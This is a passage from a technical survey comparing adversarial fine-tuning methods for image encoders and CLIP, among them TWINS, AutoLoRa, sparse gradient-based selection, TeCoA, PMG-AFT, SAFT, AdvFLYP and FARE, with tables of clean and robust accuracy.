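A small example shows the damage. An encoder computes a single feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, with $b_1=b_2=1$, and the correct answer is always twice this initial feature. Every training input has $x_2=0$. Linear probing learns the head $v=2$, which is correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning from $v=0$, in very small steps, raises $v$ and $b_1$ together and stops at about $v=1.25$ and $b_1=1.60$, where their product is 2 and the training error is zero. But $b_2$ stays at 1, because its gradient is zero whenever $x_2=0$. For the input $(0,1)$, the model therefore outputs 1.25 instead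 of 2.

If fine-tuning had started from $v=2$, there would have been no error to correct and the encoder would not have changed. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. In their experiments, this beat ordinary full fine-tuning by 1 point on data like the training set and by 10 points on shifted data, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. They studied shifts such as from photographs to sketches, but not adversarial attacks.

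A well-trained head does not protect robustness by itself. Nern and colleagues tried the same two steps, with ordinary fine-tuning, on an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.4%, compared with 3.9% when fine-tuning started from a random head and 42.2% with linear probing alone. With their ImageNet encoder, however, the two-step method raised robust accuracy from 38.4% to 44.5%.

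Hua and colleagues first trained the head by adversarial linear probing, then continued with adversarial fine-tuning. On the Swin transformer, starting fine-tuning from this head instead of a random one raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 points, averaged over five datasets and four fine-tuning methods.

The gains behind those averages varied widely by method and dataset. Full fine-tuning gained 6.2 points of robust accuracy, while adapters, LoRA and bias-only tuning gained between 0.5 and 2.2, and all three lost robustness on CUB, the bird dataset. The largest gain by far was for full fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs, from 24.8% to 45.6%. However, linear probing alone had already reached 45.5% there with the same clean accuracy, so fine-tuning after the probe added essentially nothing. Stanford Dogs consists of ImageNet photographs, so the encoder had already learned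 to tell these breeds apart, and the better head helped mainly by preventing fine-tuning from ruining what the encoder had learned.

The adversarial probe can nearly double the training time. Training the head on clean images instead takes far less time and gives part of the benefit. With full fine-tuning on Caltech256, robust accuracy was 49.1% when starting from a randomly initialized head, 52.9% from a clean-trained head and 55.4% from an adversarially trained one.

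### TWINS and AutoLoRa

Two other methods update the whole encoder but change the gradients that reach its weights. *TWINS* (Two-WIng NormliSation, in the original spelling) is for networks with batch normalisation. Liu and colleagues first tried to keep the encoder's robustness more directly, by penalising changes to its embeddings and by continuing to train on the pre-training data, but neither raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or Caltech256.

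TWINS runs two copies of the network with the same weights. The first normalises each feature with its mean and standard deviation over the current batch, and the second uses fixed statistics from adversarial pre-training. The attack targets the first copy. Each copy then processes half of the perturbed images, and training updates the shared weights using the sum of the two losses, with an adjustable coefficient on the second copy's loss. Only the first copy, with its updated statistics, is kept at test time, so the method adds almost no computation.

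The fixed statistics help partly because they carry information from pre-training. Replacing them with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 lowered both clean and robust accuracy. They also stop weight decay from inflating the gradients. Under ordinary batch normalisation, doubling the weights that feed a feature leaves its normalised value unchanged and halves the gradient. As weight decay shrinks the weights during training, the gradients therefore grow and become noisier, even though training has not found a steeper direction.

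When an adversarially pre-trained ResNet-50 was fine-tuned on five datasets, TWINS raised average clean accuracy by 2.18 points and average accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by 1.21 points compared with plain adversarial training, although robust accuracy fell slightly on two of the datasets. TWINS also reduced robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 0.8 points from its best epoch to the last, compared with 2.4 points for plain adversarial training.

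AutoLoRa, from Xu and colleagues, handles the conflict between the clean and adversarial gradients by using them to update different weights. Perturbed images go through the encoder. Clean images go through the encoder plus a LoRA branch, and their loss updates the branch but not the encoder. A divergence term pulls the encoder's predictions on perturbed images towards the branch's predictions on clean ones, so the encoder learns from clean images indirectly. The finished model doesn't include the branch.

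If $a$ is the clean accuracy on the training set, the three loss terms have these weights:

| Loss term | Weight | At $a=0.2$ | At $a=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, through the branch | $1-a$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Perturbed images, through the encoder | $a$ | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Divergence between the two predictions | $6a$ | 1.2 | 5.4 |

Training therefore starts mostly with clean images and moves towards perturbed ones as the branch becomes a better teacher. The low-rank matrices are used here to separate two objectives, not to reduce the number of trainable weights, which rises by about 5%.

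In Xu and colleagues' runs with a robust ResNet-50 on six datasets, TWINS averaged 0.5 points and AutoLoRa 1.7 points higher under AutoAttack than a TRADES-like loss. They chose each model's best epoch using the test images, which inflates all three results. With an ordinary ResNet-18, TWINS reached 26.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost double that of the TRADES-like loss and only a point below AutoLoRa. Most of the gain over the TRADES-like loss when starting from an ordinary model therefore doesn't depend on AutoLoRa's low-rank branch.

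Hua and colleagues report an average of 46.3% under PGD-10, compared with 39.3% for AutoLoRa and 36.4% for TWINS. But they used a Swin transformer and took the other two figures from ResNet-50 experiments. Their Swin transformer already reached 40.0% with plain full fine-tuning and a randomly initialized head.

### LoRA from an ordinary encoder

LoRA was competitive on a robust encoder, but the evidence about ordinary encoders is mixed. To look for a reason, *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the weights of a vision transformer after ordinary training with those of one after adversarial training. The clearest differences were in layer normalisation, which rescales the features inside each layer. Standard LoRA leaves the scales and offsets of layer normalisation frozen.

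They therefore put a trainable normalisation before each low-rank correction, so that the layer computes $Wx+BA\cdot\mathrm{LN}(x)$. They also added corrections to the patch-embedding layer and the head. Starting from an ordinary encoder, they trained about 5% of the weights and came within one or two points of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

The extra normalisation may make little difference. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tested LoRA with and without it on an ordinary vision transformer. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 39.1% with the normalisation and 38.6% without it. On a Swin transformer, the two accuracies were equal.

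These LoRA results look much better than the 1.1% that Hua and colleagues measured on Caltech256, but the two studies agree more than that figure suggests. Both used ordinary ImageNet transformers of the same size and attacks of 8/255:

| | Hua and colleagues | Wang, Ding and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank and trainable weights | 16, about 0.6 million | 32, 4.7 million |
| CIFAR-10 images | Enlarged to the encoder's usual input size | 32 by 32 pixels |
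| Optimiser | AdamW | SGD |
| Test attack | PGD-10 | PGD-20 |
| CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning | 50.5% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, LoRA | 47.7% | 41.6% |
| Harder dataset, full fine-tuning | 25.9% (Caltech256) | 18.6% (TinyImageNet) |
| Harder dataset, LoRA | 1.1% (Caltech256) | 6.7% (TinyImageNet) |

LoRA trails full fine-tuning by two to three points on CIFAR-10 in both studies, and the older study has the higher figures. LoRA does badly on the harder datasets in both studies. It reached 55.5% clean accuracy but little robustness on TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs, and it never learned the task on Caltech256.

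The difference is probably due in part to the amount of training. Forty epochs come to 4 million images on TinyImageNet but only about 590,000 on Caltech256, so the slow start typical of ordinary weights would take up a much larger share of the Caltech256 run. The irregular results on Caltech256 also suggest that some runs barely learned at all, more than that they had too few trainable weights. Bias-only tuning, which trains far fewer weights than LoRA, reached 41.1% clean accuracy on the plain vision transformer but 1.4% on Swin. The higher rank and different optimiser may also have helped, but neither study varied them one at a time.

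### Updating only the weights with the largest gradients

Wang, Ding and Wang propose training a small selection of the encoder's own weights instead of adding new ones. Starting from the pre-trained encoder, they run one epoch of adversarial training and record the average size of each weight's gradient,

$$s_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\partial L(\theta,x+\delta,y)/\partial\theta_i|\,\big].$$

They select the 5% of weights with the highest scores, looking only at the attention and feed-forward matrices, and freeze everything else for the rest of training. In practice they train 3.1 million of the vision transformer's 85.2 million weights, or 3.6%.

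The idea relies on the gradient being spread unevenly across the weights. On CIFAR-10, the top 5% of the transformer's weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient, compared with 43% in a ResNet-50.

To test whether these weights matter, they set the top 5% to zero in a fully fine-tuned robust transformer. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, whereas zeroing a random 5% left it at 39.48%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the selected weights are important to the network in general and not only to its robustness. The method depends on whether those weights need to change, and resetting them to their pre-trained values would test this more directly than zeroing them.

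In a comparison of selection rules, training a random 5% of the weights gave 11.9% robust accuracy, training the 5% with the largest gradients on clean images gave 25.4%, and training the 5% with the largest adversarial gradients gave 44.4%. Part of that gap may come from the optimiser. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so at the same learning rate the weights with the largest adversarial gradients also move furthest. Tuning the learning rate for each rule would separate the effect of which weights are trained from the effect of how far they move.

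Against LoRA and full fine-tuning, the results under AutoAttack at 8/255 were:

| Weights updated | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.2% | 40.5% | 35.9% | 14.9% |
| LoRA | 38.6% | 35.0% | 29.9% | 4.9% |
| Largest adversarial gradients | 41.6% | 38.5% | 33.2% | 14.3% |

Updating only the selected weights worked better than LoRA in every case. It roughly matched full fine-tuning on the larger vision transformer but fell two to three points short on the other two models. Clean accuracy was 2.5 to 5 points lower than with full fine-tuning in all four cases. Wang, Ding and Wang conclude that robustness calls for sparse changes rather than low-rank ones. That is a strong conclusion to draw from experiments that used the same learning rate for every method, whereas Hua and colleagues searched for a separate one for each.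 DoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, also closed more than half of the gap on ViT-B.

Updating only a few per cent of the weights saves memory, because an optimiser with momentum stores a running average of the gradient for every weight it trains. Peak memory on CIFAR-10 was 5.58 GiB, compared with 6.55 GiB for full fine-tuning and 6.13 GiB for LoRA. A training step took 1.11 seconds, about the same as full fine-tuning (1.12), because the program still computes the whole gradient and then discards most of it. LoRA took 1.63 seconds, presumably because its extra matrices add work to every step of the attack. The memory saving grows with the size of the model. For a transformer with 632 million weights and the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages per trainable weight, Wang, Ding and Wang estimate that weights, gradients and optimiser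 state would take 4.9 GiB instead of 9.4 GiB.

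## Training an image encoder against labels and captions

The fine-tuning methods so far adapt an encoder to one task, using labelled images from that task. CLIP's users often have no such images. They type in a list of classes, and whoever made the encoder robust never sees that list. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, write the goal as an average over unseen tasks $\mathcal{T}$:

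$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathcal{T}}}\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Unlike the attacker, the defender doesn't know the task or its correct labels, and so can't compute this average. In practice, the defender runs adversarial fine-tuning on a stand-in dataset, usually ImageNet or TinyImageNet, and hopes that the robustness carries over.

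*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) introduced this problem and a method for it called TeCoA. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models*, list these average accuracies for ViT-B/32, one of CLIP's smaller image encoders:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
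| None (original CLIP) | 64.56% | 6.57% |
| Standard adversarial training | 18.49% | 10.62% |
| TeCoA, visual prompts only | 53.00% | 32.00% |
| TeCoA, fine-tuning | 55.97% | 38.18% |

Mao and colleagues note that CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial examples without standard adversarial training but loses its zero-shot ability with it. It probably loses this ability because standard adversarial training doesn't require an image's embedding to stay close to the text embedding of its class, which zero-shot classification depends on.

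### Class names as the head

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, puts the text embeddings into the loss. As in zero-shot classification, the embeddings of the class descriptions serve as the head. The text encoder stays frozen, and PGD perturbs the image. Schlarmann and colleagues write the objective in this form, apart from the temperature $\tau$:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_i\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta),\psi(t_{y_i}))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta),\psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}.$$

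This is the usual cross-entropy loss with cosine similarities as the scores. CLIP's cosines lie too close together to give confident predictions unless they are divided by $\tau$. The released CLIP models use a $\tau$ of about 0.01, which turns a cosine of 0.28 into a score of 28.

Take a photograph of a dog and three classes, with invented cosines:

| Image | Dog | Cat | Car | Probability of "dog" | Loss |
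|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Perturbed, before fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| Perturbed, after fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The attack needs to change the cosines by only a few hundredths. Because the text embeddings are fixed, training can lower the loss only by changing how the image encoder embeds perturbed photographs of dogs.

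Mao and colleagues' published example run trains on ImageNet in batches of 256, with two attack steps at a radius of 1/255. Their 2022 paper compared fine-tuning with training only visual prompts. Fine-tuning worked better when the loss used text, and prompts worked better when it didn't.

### Robustness on other datasets

The 2022 paper reports an average gain in robust accuracy of more than 31 points across 16 datasets, including ImageNet, which was used for training. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained TeCoA on ImageNet and tested it on 14 other datasets, using the full AutoAttack at 1/255. The original CLIP had an average robust accuracy of 0.05% in this test.

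| Dataset | CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (ten everyday classes) | 96.4% | 91.5% | 74.9% |
| Oxford Pets | 87.3% | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| Food101 | 83.8% | 55.8% | 25.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 52.1% | 34.1% | 11.8% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 20.2% | 13.4% | 4.5% |
| Average of all 14 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 32.2% |

Robustness carries over, but unevenly. Of the images the model classified correctly when clean, the attack caused errors on about a fifth in STL-10 and about two thirds in Cars and Aircraft. ImageNet contains the everyday objects in STL-10 and more than a hundred dog breeds, so STL-10 and the dog-breed dataset hardly test unseen classes. The results for car models and aircraft variants are a better guide to tasks that ImageNet doesn't cover.

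The protection also fades quickly as the radius grows. TeCoA's average robust accuracy was 16.6% at 2/255 and 2.5% at 4/255.

Some of the robustness gained by training on ImageNet labels is specific to ImageNet's photographs, even when the classes stay the same. Xing and colleagues compared an encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet labels with one fine-tuned on captioned web images. Under PGD-10 on ImageNet, the label-trained encoder had 39.4% robust accuracy and the caption-trained encoder had 31.2%. On four other collections that share ImageNet classes, including sketches and artistic renderings, they averaged 19.7% and 20.6% respectively.

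### What the TeCoA loss leaves out

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses. First, the loss includes only the descriptions of the fine-tuning classes. If dog, cat and car were the only training classes, fine-tuning could raise the dog photograph's cosine with "A photo of a wolf." from 0.22 to 0.29 without changing the loss. A user whose list included wolves would then get the wrong answer. ImageNet's 1,000 classes constrain the encoder much more than three do, but fine-tuning on them can still distort its response to other descriptions. This is consistent with the 28-point drop in clean accuracy on Food101.

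The second weakness is that cosine similarity ignores the length of the embedding. If fine-tuning doubled the length of one image's embedding and halved another's, all cosine similarities and zero-shot predictions would stay the same. LLaVA and similar systems use the embedding without normalising its length, so they would receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Retraining the part that connects the encoder to the language model could correct this. FARE, which trains the encoder to keep its original embeddings, addresses both weaknesses and generally did better than TeCoA in these systems.

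*Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* points out a further difficulty, that the text embeddings of different classes lie very close together. If two class embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9, an image's similarity to one can exceed its similarity to the other by at most 0.45, which limits the safety margin between the classes. The paper therefore spreads the text embeddings apart before adversarial training.

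### Tying the outputs to the original model

PMG-AFT, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keeps TeCoA's attack and adds two terms to the loss that updates the weights:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_0(x+\delta)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big).$$

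Here $p_\theta$ denotes the class probabilities from the encoder being trained, and $p_0$ denotes those from the reference encoder. Cross-entropy is lowest when the encoder gives all the probability to the correct class. The first added term encourages the encoder to preserve the original CLIP's relative probabilities for the other classes, such as a higher probability for wolf than for lorry when the image shows a husky. The second reduces the difference between the outputs on perturbed and clean images, much as TRADES does.

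Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on TinyImageNet and added the terms one at a time. Because the training data stayed the same, the gains come from the loss. The averages cover TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets, with PGD-10 at 1/255:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| TeCoA and the reference term | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| TeCoA and both terms | 55.72% | 32.04% |

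The reference term recovered nearly all the clean accuracy that TeCoA had lost (the original CLIP averaged 59.98%) but added little robustness. One possible reason is that the reference encoder also receives the perturbed image. Early in fine-tuning the two encoders are almost identical, so a perturbation that fools one will usually fool the other, and the term then trains the fine-tuned encoder to match an incorrect output.

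Later studies found much smaller benefits. These are the differences between PMG-AFT and TeCoA in three studies that used the same CLIP architecture and tested with AutoAttack at 1/255:

| Study | Fine-tuning data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TinyImageNet | +8.7 points | +7.6 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | TinyImageNet | −5.7 points | +3.1 points |
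| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet | +2.9 points | +1.7 points |

The TeCoA baseline in the original comparison was weak. It averaged only 10.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Zhang and colleagues got 23.6% from TeCoA with the same fine-tuning dataset and nearly the same test datasets. PMG-AFT's gain in robustness appears in all three studies, so it is probably real, but closer to two or three percentage points than to eight. Its effect on clean accuracy seems to depend on the training settings.

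### Several descriptions per class

Zhang and colleagues suspected that TeCoA's perturbations attack the wording of a description more than the class itself. They perturbed photographs from six animal classes to lower their similarity to "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and the similarity fell for every photograph. They also compared the same photographs with fuller descriptions from a language model, for instance that a platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill. Similarity to these descriptions fell for only 64.8% of the photographs and rose for some of the others.

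This result is suggestive, but the attack in that test only lowered one similarity. TeCoA's attack maximises cross-entropy, which also increases as the image moves towards a wrong class, so its perturbations may depend less on the wording.

Their method, SAFT, asks a language model what each class looks like. CLIP's text encoder then scores every answer by its similarity to the class name, and SAFT keeps the best five, which removes most invented details. The attack tries to lower the average similarity to those $K=5$ descriptions,

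$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t_y^{(k)})\big),$$

and the weight update tries to raise it. An average of cosines is the same as a dot product between the normalised image embedding and the average of the normalised text embeddings. SAFT therefore still trains against one fixed direction per class, as TeCoA does. The direction is just less dependent on a single phrase.

In the experiments, SAFT builds on the loss of TGA-ZSR, an earlier method that also keeps the encoder's attention on the image regions that match the class text. TGA-ZSR is therefore the fair baseline. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all four ViT-B/32 encoders below on TinyImageNet at 1/255. The averages cover 15 other datasets.

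| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.1% | 26.0% | 23.6% |
| PMG-AFT | 37.4% | 27.5% | 26.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6% | 31.5% | 28.9% |
| SAFT | 55.3% | 35.4% | 30.1% |

The fuller descriptions raised robust accuracy by 3.9 points under PGD-100 but only 1.2 under AutoAttack. Without the filter that selects good descriptions, robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 1.7 points lower. SAFT also beat TGA-ZSR with each of 13 phrasings at test time, 12 of which were not used in training. SAFT needed 39 GB of memory instead of 21 GB, and each batch took 40% longer.

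Reported results for the baseline, TGA-ZSR, conflict seriously. Xing and colleagues trained it on ImageNet and measured 37.9% robust accuracy under PGD-10 but 0.07% under AutoAttack. A drop that large usually means the defence made PGD less effective without making the model robust. Zhang and colleagues measured 28.9% for the same method. They used a different training set, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the gap. SAFT shares TGA-ZSR's loss, so SAFT's robustness needs an independent test.

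Their results for a larger CLIP model also need checking. On three datasets, the reported accuracy is the same with and without an attack to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

### Captions and the pre-training loss

Xing and colleagues drop the class labels altogether. Their method, AdvFLYP (Adversarially Finetune Like You Pretrain), fine-tunes CLIP on a million image-caption pairs from the web with the contrastive loss from its pre-training. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for a batch of $N$ pairs is

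$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first part of the loss trains the model to match each image to its own caption, and the second trains it to match each caption to its own image. The second part compares each caption with all the perturbed images, so the attack has to optimise the perturbations together.

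Suppose a batch holds a dog photograph and a cat photograph with their captions. The cat caption has a cosine of 0.29 with the cat photograph and 0.25 with the dog photograph, so the model matches it to the cat photograph with a probability of 0.98. If the attacker perturbs only the dog photograph, raising its cosine with the cat caption to 0.28, that probability falls to 0.73. The loss for the cat pair rises even though the cat photograph hasn't changed. In TeCoA, by contrast, changing one image never affects another image's loss.

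The full version of AdvFLYP adds PMG-AFT's two output terms. It also penalises the distance between a perturbed image's embedding and two others: the embedding of the clean image, and the reference encoder's embedding of the perturbed image. All the encoders below trained with two attack steps at 1/255. Robust accuracy is the average over the same 14 datasets under AutoAttack:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
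|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% | 16.6% | 2.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% | 17.0% | 2.3% |
| AdvFLYP, contrastive loss only | 54.3% | 34.9% | 19.0% | 4.2% |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.8% | 37.7% | 20.4% | 4.0% |

Most of the extra robustness in the full version comes from the output terms. The embedding terms mainly improve clean accuracy. Used alone, they raised it from 54.3% to 57.5% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

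Batches of fewer than 256 pairs gave poor results. Batches of 512 or 1,024 improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness, possibly because two attack steps are too few to find good perturbations for so many linked images. Training the text encoder as well lowered robust accuracy from 37.7% to 33.9%, which supports freezing it, as TeCoA does.

### Loss or data

AdvFLYP changes the loss, the text and the images all at once. Xing and colleagues ran further experiments that partly separate them, again with AutoAttack at 1/255:

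| Images and text | Main loss | Added terms | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, class names | Cross-entropy | Output | 33.9% |
| ImageNet, class names | Contrastive | Output | 33.3% |
| ImageNet, generated captions | Contrastive | Output and embedding | 36.9% |
| Web images, web captions | Contrastive | Output and embedding | 37.7% |

Switching to the contrastive loss brought no benefit while the text was still class names, but that test puts the contrastive loss at a disadvantage. A batch of 256 ImageNet images contains about 33 pairs from the same class, and the loss treats each image in a pair as a mismatch for the other's identical description.

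Replacing the class names with captions from a vision-language model added 3.6 points. The embedding terms changed at the same time, but elsewhere they had affected robustness by less than half a point. Replacing ImageNet's images and the generated captions with web pairs added only 0.8 points. By these figures, most of the gain in robustness comes from richer text combined with a loss that can use it, although Xing and colleagues stress the benefit of matching CLIP's pre-training data. The choice of images mattered more on particular tasks. Captioned ImageNet was better for pets (65.0% against 59.9%), while web pairs were better for cars (24.6% against 19.3%).

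The training data affect clean accuracy even without adversarial training. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 ImageNet images lowered CLIP's average clean accuracy over the 14 datasets from 62.0% to 60.5%, while fine-tuning on 100,000 image-caption pairs from the web left it almost unchanged at 62.1%. TeCoA lowered the average by more than ten points, so most of that drop must come from the adversarial training.

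The loss also affects clean accuracy. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models with TeCoA, PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP on the same caption collection, CC3M. PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP both had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA in every zero-shot comparison it lists, and differences in data can't explain this gap.

The amount of data had a larger effect than most of these choices. The full version of AdvFLYP fell from 37.7% to 31.8% robust accuracy when trained on 100,000 web pairs instead of a million, which put it slightly below plain TeCoA trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled images.

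## Training an image encoder to keep its original embedding

The methods for CLIP described so far all need text, whether class names, fuller descriptions or captions. FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), a method by Schlarmann and colleagues, needs no text. It trains a new encoder to give each perturbed image the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean image. An encoder that did this perfectly could replace the original in any system built on it, and no other part would need retraining.

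### The FARE loss

Write $\phi$ for the encoder in training and $\phi_0$ for the reference encoder. The objective is

$$\min_\phi\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(x_i+\delta)-\phi_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

The formula contains no label because the reference encoder supplies the target. Training can use any collection of images and does not involve the text encoder.

A single loss trains the encoder both to be robust and to stay close to the original. Suppose the worst perturbation of an image leaves its embedding at a distance $r$ from the target, which is the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. The epsilon ball includes the zero perturbation, so the new clean embedding is also within $r$ of the target. Every perturbed embedding is within $r$ of the target too, and therefore within $2r$ of the new clean embedding. If $r$ were zero for every image, the encoder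 would reproduce the original embeddings exactly, and no perturbation in the ball would change them.

In practice $r$ stays well above zero, and then minimising the loss can improve robustness while reducing fidelity. Suppose a single feature has a reference value of 3. Encoder A outputs 3 for the clean image, but an attack can move its output to anywhere between 1 and 5. Encoder B outputs 2.5 for the clean image, and an attack can move its output to anywhere between 1.5 and 3.5. The worst squared distances from 3 are 4 for A and 2.25 for B, so B has the lower FARE loss even though it changes the clean embedding.

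As in TRADES, the attack needs a random start. Before the first weight update the two encoders are identical, so the distance between their embeddings and its input gradient are both zero at the clean image. PGD starting there would never move, and because the weight gradient would also be zero, the weights would never change. For example, if the encoder is $\phi(x)=3x$, a perturbation $\delta$ gives a squared distance of $9\delta^2$. Its gradient, $18\delta$, is zero at $\delta=0$ but points away from zero everywhere else.

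### How far the embedding may move

Zero-shot classification depends on cosines between image and text embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that, for any text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\;\le\;\min\!\Big(\frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\Big)\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2.$$

If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies at a distance of 1 from it, the embedding's cosine with any other vector can change by no more than $2/10\times1=0.2$. The limit can be tightened to about 0.1, because a shift of 1 turns a vector of length 10 by at most 5.7 degrees.

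Neither limit guarantees that the prediction stays the same. In the earlier example, the dog photograph had a cosine of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat", so changes of less than 0.02 in each could reverse the prediction.

Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far the embeddings really moved, on 500 ImageNet images with attacks at 4/255. These are average squared distances from the original clean embedding:

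| Encoder and training radius | Clean image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA moves the embedding of a clean image far from the original, and an attack then adds little to that distance. FARE keeps both the clean and attacked embeddings much closer to the original. Training FARE at the larger radius makes it somewhat less faithful to the original on clean images but more stable under attack.

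A squared distance of 47.6 is a distance of about 6.9. At that distance, the theorem guarantees that cosines change by at most 0.03 only if the embedding has a length of at least 460, and CLIP's embeddings are far shorter. FARE must therefore keep its zero-shot accuracy for some other reason. One possible reason is that a prediction depends only on the differences between cosines, so changing them all by the same amount doesn't affect it.

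The theorem also doesn't cover the vectors LLaVA receives. FARE's loss includes only the class token, a single vector that summarises the image, while LLaVA reads the vectors for all the image patches from the encoder's second-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all the vectors in the loss, which took more memory and computation but brought no improvement. The evidence that LLaVA works with the new encoder without retraining therefore comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

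### FARE against TeCoA

The main experiment used ViT-L/14, the CLIP image encoder inside LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. Schlarmann and colleagues trained it with FARE and with TeCoA for two epochs on ImageNet, using PGD-10. They put the computation at about 0.2% of that used for CLIP's original training. The earlier method of counting computation gives a similar figure, 0.16%. CLIP's training processed 12.8 billion images and FARE's processed 2.6 million, each of which needed about eight times as much computation because of the attack.

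They then put each encoder into LLaVA and left the rest of the system unchanged. The scores below average two captioning datasets and two question-answering datasets:

| Encoder and training radius | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

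When trained at 4/255, FARE scored 9.8 points higher than TeCoA on clean images and 2.3 points higher under attack at that radius. FARE did better on clean images in all four datasets. Its lead under attack came mostly from captioning, and TeCoA was ahead by 31.7 to 30.5 on VQAv2, the larger of the two question-answering sets. The attacks covered only 500 images per dataset, so differences of one or two points mean little. Results were similar in OpenFlamingo, except that FARE trained at 2/255 was less robust at 4/255 than TeCoA trained at the same radius (11.9 against 13.3).

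Measured robustness depends on the choice of attack as much here as it does for classifiers. When OpenFlamingo used FARE's encoder, an older attack with perturbations limited to 4/255 left a caption score of 55.6. The series of attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues used for their main results lowered the score to 21.7 in about an eighth of the time.

For zero-shot classification, they used the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack on ImageNet and 13 other datasets:

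| Encoder and training radius | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

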